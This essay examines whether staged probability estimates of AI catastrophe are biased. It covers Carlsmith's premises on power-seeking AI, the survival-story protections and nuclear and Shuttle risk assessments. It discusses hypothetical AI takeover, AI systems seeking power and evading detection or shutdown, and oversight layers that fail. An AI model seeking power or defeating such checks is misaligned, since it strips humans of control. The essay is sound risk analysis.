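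On eight of MacGregor and Armstrong's ten problems, the lower and upper quartiles were both higher for people who multiplied parts than for people who guessed directly. For example, the true number of Argentine immigrants was 2,800. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, and the middle half of the multiplied ones from about 4,000 to 550,000. MacGregor and Armstrong did not set out to test whether multiplication biases estimates in one direction, but these results suggest that it has no general tendency to produce low answers. The worry about low answers arises only for probabilities, perhaps because a probability can never exceed 1, whereas the components of a quantity can be any size.

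Errors compound in both cases. MacGregor and Armstrong pointed out that if two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. If six stage probabilities are each 20% too low, their product is about a quarter of what it should be. MacGregor warns in the review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* that multiplication is especially sensitive to such correlated errors. If half of the errors were upward instead, much of the effect would cancel.

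Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for probability distributions instead of single numbers. People estimated several points of a distribution for quantities from an almanac. Some did this directly, some for components the experimenters had chosen, and some for components they had identified themselves. The last condition is closer to what Carlsmith did, since he chose his own stages, but the answers were still quantities that anyone could look up.

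*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* is more relevant to the dispute because it tested probabilities. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. They gave a probability directly for some answers, while for others they gave probabilities under different assumptions about a related event, which the researchers then combined. The combined probabilities were more accurate, and more consistent when students answered again later. The researchers attributed the gain to less random error.

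That method averages conditional probabilities, however, whereas a staged estimate multiplies them. Suppose someone estimating the chance that a bridge will close gives a storm a probability of 0.5, and gives closure a probability of 0.8 with a storm and 0.2 without one. The total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If one conditional probability were 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the errors would cancel. The calculation also includes the case where no storm arrives, so it cannot omit a route to closure the way a simple product can. The students' success is therefore good evidence for conditional reasoning, but only weak evidence for multiplying a long series of probabilities.

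Much of the other research on probabilities also concerns random error rather than bias, and estimates with little random error can still be consistently too low. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for the random error in an estimate made from parts, and *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyzes how the number of parts affects precision.

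*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for tests of multiplying probabilities to forecast yes-or-no events and found almost none. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised at how little research the previous 25 years had produced. The successes they listed were mostly in projecting a series of figures, where forecasters did better by judging the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. They also passed on a warning that splitting a question can reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or when the extra questions tire people. A late stage of an AI catastrophe, conditional on four unprecedented events, is surely less familiar than most of what these experiments asked about.

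The post's original title treated this gap as evidence against decomposition. The author changed it after a reader objected that the evidence against the method was as thin as the evidence for it. In one relevant study of real-world forecasts, however, 36 participants judged compound events as wholes and performed about as well on them as on simple events. The researchers took this as evidence against breaking compound events into parts.

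Data on skilled forecasters would be more useful than another experiment with students. One critic believes that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, but calls it the default method of very good forecasters and admits to having seen no good evidence of the bias in their results. Nobody can yet score the superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's premises.

### What the experiments imply about direction

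The laboratory results show that people's answers depend on the list of stages, but not that multiplying stage probabilities generally gives too low an estimate. Some of the effects could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on how likely the stages really are, which is the point in dispute. If Soares is right that most of Carlsmith's premises deserve about 95%, a tendency to shift probabilities toward one half would make nearly everyone's product much too low, but the same tendency would make most people's products too high if the philosopher David Thorstad is right that the risk is far below one in a million. Soares therefore can't use this tendency as independent evidence for a high estimate, because he would first have to show that the stages are likely, which is most of his case.

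Forgetting a route, by contrast, can only lower the total. The fault-tree results apply reasonably well here. If mechanics with 15 years' experience overlook the ignition system when it is missing from a diagram, people who have never seen an AI catastrophe will probably overlook some of the ways one could happen. But the size of the error can't be applied to AI estimates, because the researchers removed branches they knew to be important, whereas the routes missing from an AI estimate may be numerous or negligible.

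The experiments on conjunctions apply less well to estimates of AI risk. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the contents of each bag, and the draws were independent, so there was a correct answer and an early success did not change the probability of later ones. People estimating the risk from AI have to judge the probabilities and how the stages depend on one another. They have usually thought about the question for months and have some knowledge of the biases involved, which might reduce their errors or lead them to overcorrect.

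*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes a direct test that would take four forecasters less than six hours each. They would divide 70 questions among themselves, spend 20 minutes on each, and choose at random whether to split it into stages. This would produce about 35 staged forecasts, too few to test accuracy on small probabilities. If the forecasters put each event at 2% and the correct figure was 4%, they would expect 0.7 events and see 1.4 on average. They would need something like a thousand forecasts, with 20 events expected at 2% and 40 at 4%, to detect the difference.

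The test would be more informative if the events were more likely. Suppose each of six stages has a correct probability of 0.9. The forecaster in the example, whose answers move a fifth of the way to one half, would give answers that multiply to 30%, while the outcome would happen 53% of the time. Over 35 questions, that is the difference between about 10 events and 19, which even this small experiment would have a good chance of detecting.

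## Omitted routes, and which outcome is made to need every stage

Carlsmith's product leaves out any catastrophe that happens even though one of his premises is false. He and Soares discussed such cases in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Soares mostly had in mind accidental releases, which Carlsmith had already mentioned, and strange exceptions to one of the conditions. Carlsmith suggested a case in which alignment is easy but people still get it wrong.

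Carlsmith doubted that these cases account for much of the risk. His first premise is close to necessary, because an AI without planning and strategic awareness has little reason to seek power. The last three hold in any AI takeover that ruins humanity's future, since such a takeover also disempowers people and does more than a trillion dollars of damage. He thought that basically all the main stories of doom also involve the remaining two premises, about incentives and difficulty. He did not think the exceptions made up close to half of the total risk.

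The correction could still be large. If the exceptions made up 40% of the total, his 5.1% would become 8.5%. In the original report he offered to add one or two percentage points, which would put the exceptions at 16% to 28% of the total.

### Estimating the risk when a premise is false

A direct way to settle the size of the omission is to ask how likely catastrophe is if a particular premise fails. Every future in which some premise is false has a first false premise, so the total risk is

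P(catastrophe) = P(all premises hold) + the sum, over the premises, of P(this premise is the first to fail) × P(catastrophe | this premise is the first to fail).

Carlsmith's 2021 credences already supply the probability that each premise is the first to fail.

| First premise to fail | Probability | How an AI takeover could still ruin the future |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 35% | Hardly at all by 2070 |
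| Strong incentives to build them | 13% | Someone builds them out of curiosity |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 31% | Accidental release, or carelessness |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 7% | Hardly at all, since a takeover does more damage than that |
| Permanent disempowerment | 8% | Not at all, since there is no takeover |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.3% | Not at all, by definition |
| None | 5% | All six premises hold |

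Only the second and third rows leave much room for an omitted route, and together they cover 44% of futures. Adding one or two percentage points to the total implies that catastrophe has a chance of roughly 2% to 5% in those futures. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 25% chance when the first three premises all hold. He is therefore assuming that weak incentives or easier alignment would make catastrophe five to eleven times less likely. If they only halved the chance, omitted routes would add 5.5 points and more than double his estimate.

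I expect the third row to cause most of the disagreement. Carlsmith's premise is that safe systems are *much* harder to build, so it is false if safety is trivial and also if safe systems cost, say, 20% more. Developers in a race might decline to pay the extra 20%. An author could split that row in two and give each part its own chance of catastrophe.

### Catastrophes of other kinds

Carlsmith was estimating only the risk from AI systems that seek power for themselves, so some other routes to catastrophe fall outside his subject. Eli Lifland, who reviewed his draft, gave the six premises probabilities that multiply to 30%, but predicted that he would put the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35% to 40%. Those figures imply a 7% to 14% chance of such a catastrophe if at least one premise fails.

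*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* lists kinds of catastrophe, estimates how likely each is with and without a loss of human control over AI, and assesses whether humanity could recover. It concludes that the chance of an existential catastrophe is comparable in the two cases. If so, loss of control should not be a necessary stage. Suppose loss of control has a 30% chance of happening, and an existential catastrophe has a 20% chance whether or not control is lost. A model that requires loss of control gives 6%, while the total is 20%. But the post relies partly on public forecasts whose reasoning is unclear, so its comparison is rough.

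A catastrophe also doesn't need a single powerful AI that does something terrible. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a deliberately started nuclear war. An accumulative risk builds up as widespread use of AI weakens political, economic and military systems, until a shock they could once have absorbed brings them down. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis in which banks gradually reduce their cash reserves and nobody notices the danger until one bank's failure spreads to the others.

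Omitting a route can also distort policy decisions. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that some dangers call for restricting access to advanced models and AI research, while the danger that a few people gain too much power may call for widening access. Suppose a restriction lowers the risk from misaligned AI from 5% to 3% but raises the risk of permanent tyranny from 2% to 5%. Someone who estimated only the misalignment risk would favor the restriction, even though the total risk rises from 7% to 8% if the two outcomes do not overlap.

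### Survival as the outcome that needs everything to go right

Soares's more basic objection was that Carlsmith had chosen the wrong outcome, catastrophe, to break into necessary stages. Carlsmith had tried reversing his argument by listing the ways humanity could escape, and put the chance of escape at about 95%. Soares replied that this did not test the framing, because both versions require everything to go wrong before humanity is lost. Under that requirement, even odds on each of the six premises give a 63 in 64 chance of survival.

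Soares wanted an argument in which survival needs several things at once. In an example from his comments, humanity is alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to look suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own numbers. He argued that an author should have to reconcile an account in which catastrophe needs several things to happen with one in which survival does.

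Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that none of the three conditions is strictly necessary. Humanity might survive even if AI arrived within 20 years, and a less competent research community might still solve the problem if it were easy. The argument therefore depends mostly on how sure we are that survival requires all three.

Two people could accept 50%, 75% and 60% and still disagree almost completely about the risk, because they could choose different values for that missing number. At least one condition fails in 77.5% of futures. If humanity survives none of those, its chance of survival is 22.5%. If it survives 30% of them, its chance rises to about 46%. To reach Carlsmith's 95%, it would have to survive about 94% of them, even if it always survives when all three conditions hold.

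Soares later gave a longer version, with sixteen conditions under three headings: the state of the world, technical progress on alignment, and the conduct of the organizations that build AI. For example, researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the leading team must not leak its technology. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He did not get this figure by multiplying, which would give only a 3% chance of survival even if each condition had an 80% chance of being met. He accepted that the conditions are correlated through humanity's general competence, and that good technical solutions might make up for bad organizations. He also wrote that listing more problems could never push the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about that competence.

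One reader noticed that Soares's list assumed an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith had found the same gap in the shorter example. A condition belongs on a list of requirements for survival only if failing to meet it is usually fatal, and the list does not include the probability that failure would be fatal.

Carlsmith replied more broadly that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness", which a good author tries to find. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but thought that for AI, survival was more properly the conjunctive outcome. He argued that Carlsmith's way of listing escapes would make the probability of survival much too high unless Carlsmith was very good at assigning extreme conditional probabilities.

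### Avoiding disaster or reaching safety

Lifland objected that Carlsmith's premises focus on whether humanity avoids a catastrophe. He thought people should instead ask whether humanity reaches a state where catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. He compared this to strategy board games, in which players aim for positions that are likely to lead to a win. For humanity, such a position might be a world where the major developers have agreed to slow down, safe AI systems monitor for dangerous ones, and alignment research is going well.

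He expected Carlsmith's framing to lower people's estimates because it encourages them to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would take over. But safety requires that nobody deploys a system that would. If many groups can build such a system, some premises may deserve very high probabilities, which people are reluctant to assign.

Carlsmith agreed that his report could say more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys such systems. But he thought a good long-term future was too broad a target, because estimating its probability would mean considering pandemics, human misuse of well-behaved AI, and futures that are merely disappointing. Lifland accepted this, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

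The two questions also have different answers when there is a deadline. By 2070 humanity might have suffered a catastrophe, reached lasting safety, or done neither. Someone could assign these outcomes probabilities of 5%, 30% and 65%. This is consistent with Carlsmith's 5%, even though a 30% chance of lasting safety sounds alarming, because most of the futures without lasting safety are still undecided in 2070. Lifland's framing is more informative about the long run, when those undecided futures will have to end in either catastrophe or lasting safety.

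### The four protections in "AI Survival Stories"

Cappelen and colleagues organize their estimate around survival, but they use the same arithmetic as Carlsmith. They call their model a Swiss cheese model, after the idea that each layer of protection against accidents has holes, and disaster happens only if the holes line up. The layers here are their four protections, all of which must fail for destruction to occur.

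They argue that every layer has serious weaknesses. Technical barriers may not hold, because AI systems could help improve AI, and because millions of merely human-level systems in charge of weapons and industry might be dangerous enough. A ban would require rival countries to give up large benefits and comply for thousands of years. AI systems that were indifferent to people might have goals compatible with ours, but they would still compete with us for resources, and companies would keep building more useful ones. Detecting and disabling dangerous systems depends on fallible people and switches that can fail.

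Several imaginary forecasters show how the result varies. The table gives the chance that each layer holds if the earlier ones have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical barriers | Ban | Compatible goals | Detection and disabling | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
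| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues write that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but 6,561 is actually the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99%, about three times the pessimist's 34%. The preprint also has a smaller slip in its figures for a hesitant forecaster, who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of holding. It lists the resulting risk as between about 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

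Cappelen and colleagues' conclusion that the risk is at least 5% depends heavily on the moderate optimist, who gives each layer a 50% chance of holding. Raising each chance to 53% brings the risk below 5%, and raising each to 60% brings it to 2.6%. They also argue, without using even odds, that someone who gives the first two layers together an 80% chance of holding must give the other two together at least a 75% chance to keep the risk from exceeding 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but someone who expects AI to go well may find 75% quite reasonable.

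The result also depends on the number of layers. Four layers with even odds give 1 in 16, the figure Soares's rule gives for any four-stage argument, so his objection to Carlsmith applies here too. Cappelen and colleagues told Dung they were happy to add a fifth survival story, in which many powerful AI systems keep one another in check. If that layer had more than a 20% chance of holding once the others had failed, it would bring the moderate optimist's estimate below 5%. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure how safe such a world would be, since the systems might fight one another and the aligned ones might be weaker.

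They accept Dung's point that leaving out ways to survive makes their figure an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare listing ways to survive to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. It would be odd if he stayed away for a reason not on the list. But that expectation comes from having seen many friends miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilization survive powerful AI. Even the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment, who knew cars far better than anyone knows this subject, gave too little weight to causes missing from the diagram.

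The product may not even be an upper bound if doom includes every disaster that AI might cause, because the bound holds only if each protection is enough to prevent doom. Cappelen and colleagues mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over an AI race without ever building powerful AI, in which case the technical barriers would have held but the catastrophe would still have happened. In reply to Vredenburgh, they say that weaker AI systems that slowly caused extinction would count as powerful enough for the technical barriers to have failed. This fits slow extinction into the existing categories, but it improves the estimate only if forecasters consider slow extinction when they choose the first probability.

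### The burden of proof

The stated advantage of survival stories is that they make sceptics explain how humanity will survive, instead of only criticizing stories of doom. Vredenburgh welcomes this because it makes people state their assumptions about institutions as well as about AI. Svarc (2025), however, argues in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen and colleagues have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity. They reply that their challenges are only meant to lower the probability of alignment, and that they never claimed to prove it would fail.

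Dung takes the survival stories to show that neither side in particular bears the burden of proof, so neither may treat its view as the default. That seems right for a probability estimate. The moderate optimist gives humanity about a 94% chance of survival but cannot say which protection will save it. Asking for one convincing survival story would make the optimist look unreasonable, because each story has only an even chance of working if the earlier ones fail. Asking a pessimist for one convincing story of destruction is unfair in the same way.

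Survival stories are also useful because they show that, although humanity needs only one protection to work, that protection may require many things to go right. A ban, for instance, requires decision-makers to become convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before, a ban has a 34% chance.

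Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight of dangerous systems must hold for thousands of years, so small risks accumulate. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, the chance would be about 82%. Better safety technology might reduce the risk in this way, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the decline would be steady, because new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to control them. The pessimistic conclusion depends on how often that happens and how dangerous it is, and multiplying yearly survival probabilities cannot establish either.

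### Long lists of dangers

An author who wants a high estimate can misuse the format as easily as one who wants a low estimate. One way is to commit the reverse fallacy, which is to overestimate the probabilities of many separate routes to disaster. According to the forum post that describes this fallacy, people rarely add up the probabilities. They more often call the case for something "disjunctive" and let the audience feel that it must be likely.

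The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) says the hypothesis that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans "has a disjunctive character", because any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. This form of argument is legitimate if each advantage really would be enough. If four independent advantages each have a 40% chance of working, there is an 87% chance that at least one works. But if all four depend on the same doubtful assumption, the total could be as low as 40%. A reader can't tell which case applies from the number of advantages listed.

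The other way is to list everything that must go right. In an imaginary dialogue by Zack Davis, a pessimist named Doomimir argues that two dozen things may change as AI systems become too strong for people to correct. Even if researchers anticipate three-quarters of these changes, he says, some of their solutions will fail, and they will still face the changes they did not foresee. His opponent, Simplicia, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. If each of 24 changes has a 95% chance of going well, all of them go well only 29% of the time. For a 90% chance overall, each would need about 99.6%, a number most people would hesitate to give.

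Simplicia compares this to arguing in advance that nobody could build a program that makes attractive pictures, because it would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, and which colors go together, among other things, and could fail at any of them. Such programs now exist, because learning one of these things well is closely connected to learning the others. Doomimir calls her question stupid and does not answer it.

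A reader of the dialogue gave a better answer, that nobody got image generation right on the first attempt. The early programs made bizarre pictures, and developers were able to improve them step by step because a bad picture does no great harm. Doomimir's argument is about a situation where the first serious failure is fatal. This is a real difference between the two cases, though it doesn't justify the figure of two dozen, which Doomimir made up, or show that the changes are independent.

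### What would make one framing correct

Catastrophe and survival are opposites, so complete estimates of the two must add up to 100%. Framing the question around one or the other affects which mistakes an author is likely to make, but not the right answer. A list of necessary stages describes an outcome well if the outcome rarely happens when a stage fails. We can test either side's list by asking Carlsmith how likely catastrophe is if alignment is not very hard, and Soares how likely survival is if there are fewer than 20 years to prepare. If either answer is far from zero, that author's list needs another term.

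Often neither a conjunctive nor a disjunctive framing fits the whole problem. Suppose that 20 developers each have three safeguards, and that a developer releases a fatal AI only if all three fail. If each safeguard has a 40% chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed, each developer has a 6.4% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the developers are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 73%. An author who considers only one developer will report 6.4%, which illustrates Lifland's complaint. But if all 20 use the same safeguards and these fail together, 6.4% may be nearly right for the total risk.

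The 73% also depends on the other developers carrying on as before when one has a narrow escape. If a near miss makes everyone improve their safeguards, the later chances of failure fall, and survival no longer requires 20 separate successes with the original safeguards. Carlsmith expects something like this. He thinks developers will deploy AI in limited settings, see what goes wrong and withdraw it when necessary, and he considers it misleading to imagine them pressing one big button and hoping for the best. Soares expects few useful warnings. They disagree about which outcome is conjunctive largely because they disagree about whether people will get to learn from serious failures before one is fatal.

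## Staged probability models in engineering

Engineering is a better comparison for staged AI estimates than the sales funnels Kaufman used. A shop sees customers every day, but engineers multiply conditional probabilities to estimate rare failures, including accidents that have never happened. The results have proved useful, so a defender of staged AI estimates can argue that the method should also be legitimate for AI if AI risk is similar enough to the risks engineers study.

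### Event trees and fault trees

The best-known example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called by its report number, WASH-1400. It was the first full-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment, which examines both how likely accidents are and what their consequences would be.

The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree. They let engineers estimate how often a system will fail even if it never has, because its pumps, valves and operators have failed often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates.

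Suppose a cooling pipe at a nuclear plant breaks once in 100 years. Emergency cooling must then start, or the fuel melts. If the fuel melts, only the containment building keeps the radioactivity in, and it fails one time in ten. Emergency cooling needs a valve to open and at least one of two pumps to run. The valve sticks once in 100,000 attempts, and each pump fails once in 1,000.

In the fault tree, the two pumps meet at an "and" gate, because cooling survives unless both fail. The engineer multiplies their probabilities and gets one in a million, assuming the pumps are independent. The result meets the valve at an "or" gate, because either problem is enough to stop the cooling. Here the engineer adds, and gets 11 in a million. (Strictly, she should subtract the chance that both problems happen at once, but it is negligible.)

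That number goes into the event tree. In 100 million years of operation, spread over many identical plants, a pipe breaks a million times. Emergency cooling fails after 11 of these breaks, and radioactivity escapes in about one of those 11 cases. The chain rule gives the same answer, since 1/100 × 11/1,000,000 × 1/10 is about 1 in 91 million per year.

Engineers multiply conditional probabilities along each path to an accident, then add across the many paths a plant has. WASH-1400 screened thousands of paths before combining the probabilities of those that could melt the core. Carlsmith's six premises are more like a single path through an event tree. The engineering precedent therefore supports multiplying probabilities along a path, but not treating the result as the total risk.

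### Common-cause failure

The example assumed that the pumps fail independently. If a tenth of each pump's failures instead have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a mistake that the same mechanic makes on each, that cause disables both pumps once in 10,000 attempts. Each pump also fails separately with probability 0.0009, but the chance that both do so on the same attempt is less than one in a million. Both pumps therefore fail about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often as they would if all their failures were independent.

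| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

A third pump hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too. In the plant above, the shared cause raises the number of cooling failures from 11 to about 111, and radioactivity escapes 11 times instead of once. An engineer who tested the pumps one at a time would still measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, even though the second pump fails about 1 time in 10 when the first has failed.

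In March 1975, shortly before the final version of WASH-1400 came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several supposedly independent safety systems, as Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) describe in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The fire began with a human error, and the builders had broken rules about keeping the cables of duplicate systems apart. After five and a half hours, workers had lost control of all eleven valves that relieve pressure in the reactor, and the only remaining source of water was a pump designed for another purpose, but they repaired the valves in time.

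Lewis and colleagues also listed earthquakes, human error, acts of violence, and floods and tsunamis among the events that can defeat several safeguards at once. In 2011 a tsunami flooded backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted.

Engineers can know that common causes exist without knowing how likely they are. WASH-1400 estimated the probability that three neighboring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to enter the core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, they fail together once in a million. The study treated these figures as a lower and an upper bound and took their geometric mean, one in a billion.

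Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two bounds on a logarithmic scale, and they thought the lower bound absurdly low. An ordinary average of the two bounds is about one in two million, 500 times the study's answer. The choice between these averages also greatly affected Bates's estimate of AI risk.

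Unlike Bates, the engineers could check an estimate against operating experience. Operators of an American-designed reactor in Germany had found its emergency shutdown system out of order during a test. That was one failure in 659 years of reactor operation in the United States and abroad. Assuming that a fault lasts two weeks before a monthly test finds it, and that a reactor needs an emergency shutdown six times a year, the system would fail about 6 times in 100,000 demands, four to five times WASH-1400's estimate. A single failure is weak evidence, but it meant the reviewers did not have to rely only on their own opinions.

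### How the reactor estimates have fared

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. By then, American commercial reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which was far too short a record to distinguish a chance of 1 in 20,000 from 1 in 2,000.

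The executive summary said that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the summary presented the low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". After heavy criticism, the commission appointed the physicist Harold Lewis to lead an outside review.

The reviewers called the method "sound" and recommended using it more widely where there were enough data or experts with relevant experience. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to a reactor well enough to be highly confident that the risk was far below what experience had already ruled out. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode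 of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis told the interviewer it was "exactly right" that the findings might be correct but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

Other reviewers did judge the direction of the error. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulatory staff thought the 1974 draft generally overestimated the likelihood of accidents. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* drew on work for the electricity industry and concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. It agreed that the uncertainty range was too narrow, by a factor of 13. An industry report that *WASH-1400* (1981) cites accepted that the study had perhaps understated the uncertainty, but not necessarily by much.

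Critics of nuclear power expect risk studies to underestimate the danger. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, complains that the studies assume that aging does no damage, that the vessels holding reactor cores never break, and that workers make far fewer mistakes than experience shows.

Lewis and colleagues found reasons to think the study's estimate was too low and reasons to think it was too high. The study had handled common causes badly, which could make its estimate too low. But it also took little account of people's ability to improvise, which saved the reactor at Browns Ferry, and omitting that ability makes a core melt look more likely than it is. Their careful review of one of the largest staged estimates ever made could not establish that it was too low, which is evidence against the claim that such estimates always are.

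One comparison fits the suspicion that splitting a risk into stages lowers the estimate. In 1957 the US government polled experts about an accident that could kill 3,400 people, and put its probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. WASH-1400 put an accident with 3,300 early deaths at about one in a billion. However, WASH-1400 said that earlier studies had deliberately exaggerated the consequences, so the experts may have been judging a more probable accident that would have killed far fewer people. No accident on that scale has tested either estimate.

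### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, less than seven months after the Lewis review, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At WASH-1400's central estimate of the melt rate, the chance of at least one melt in 659 reactor-years is about 3%. At the top of its range, which is five times higher, the chance is about 15%. The accident was surprising if the central estimate was right, but it hardly refuted the study. It was stronger evidence against the suggestion that the estimate was 12 times too high, which implies a chance of about 0.3%.

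The observed rate of one melt in 659 reactor-years was also an uncertain guide. It is 30 times WASH-1400's rate, but a single accident can easily come early by chance. WASH-1400 had analyzed two reactors in detail, neither of them at Three Mile Island, and applied the results to about 100. Lewis and colleagues had objected that this ignored differences between plants. For example, many reactors lacked an automatic pump control that cut the calculated probability of one kind of melt by a factor of ten.

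The study did better as a guide to what might go wrong. It had identified small leaks, minor disturbances that require a shutdown, and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research and regulation did not reflect this. At Three Mile Island, a minor disturbance shut the reactor down, a valve stuck open and leaked cooling water, and operators who misunderstood the problem cut back the emergency cooling. According to the commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), critics had seemed to doom the study to irrelevance until "a major reactor accident" changed that.

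The analysis had already led to at least one repair. It found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to the risk of a melt in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the problem had been fixed in the reactors with that valve. The repair was worth making whether the total risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

There is therefore good evidence that staged models have been useful, but mostly for finding and comparing weak points. Lewis and colleagues recommended avoiding absolute probabilities unless engineers had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty. People who quote a single percentage for AI catastrophe are using the method to estimate an absolute probability, the use that these reviewers trusted least.

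### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost two Space Shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

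The final record of two losses in 135 flights strongly favors the engineers' estimate. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights is about 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

The Shuttle case is better evidence about the inputs to a staged model than about multiplying them, because Feynman does not trace the managers' figure to a product of stages. He quotes a NASA document in which unmanned programs use numerical probabilities, manned programs rely on "engineering judgment", and the chance of success on a manned flight is "necessarily very close to 1.0". A safety officer had instead looked at the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, the same general type as the Shuttle's boosters, and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. After allowing for early design errors and more careful inspection, Feynman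 thought a failure rate a little below 1 in 100 was possible, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

Experts disagreed almost as widely about a single part, the main engine. An independent consultant put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's engineers at its Marshall center said 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, and managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman used the test record, which showed about 16 serious engine failures in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three of these failures came in the second half of that time, so he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A flight uses an engine for about 500 seconds, which makes the risk about 1 in 500 per engine. Someone building a fault tree for the Shuttle could have cited experts for engine figures that differed by a factor of a thousand.

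The managers also misread their warnings. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody understood the joint. The managers had counted these flights as successes, but a near miss helps an engineer estimate a risk only if she treats it as a failure that needs explaining.

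### How similar AI risk is

Reactor engineers can often count failures of individual parts long before a whole plant fails. Lewis and colleagues imagine an accident that requires three independent events, each with a 1 in 100 chance. In 10,000 opportunities, the first event happens about 100 times and the first two happen together about once, while the full accident has only a 1% chance of happening. (They say the first two events would occur 10,000 times, but that is the number of opportunities.) Engineers can therefore use these counts to correct most of their probability estimates before a full accident happens.

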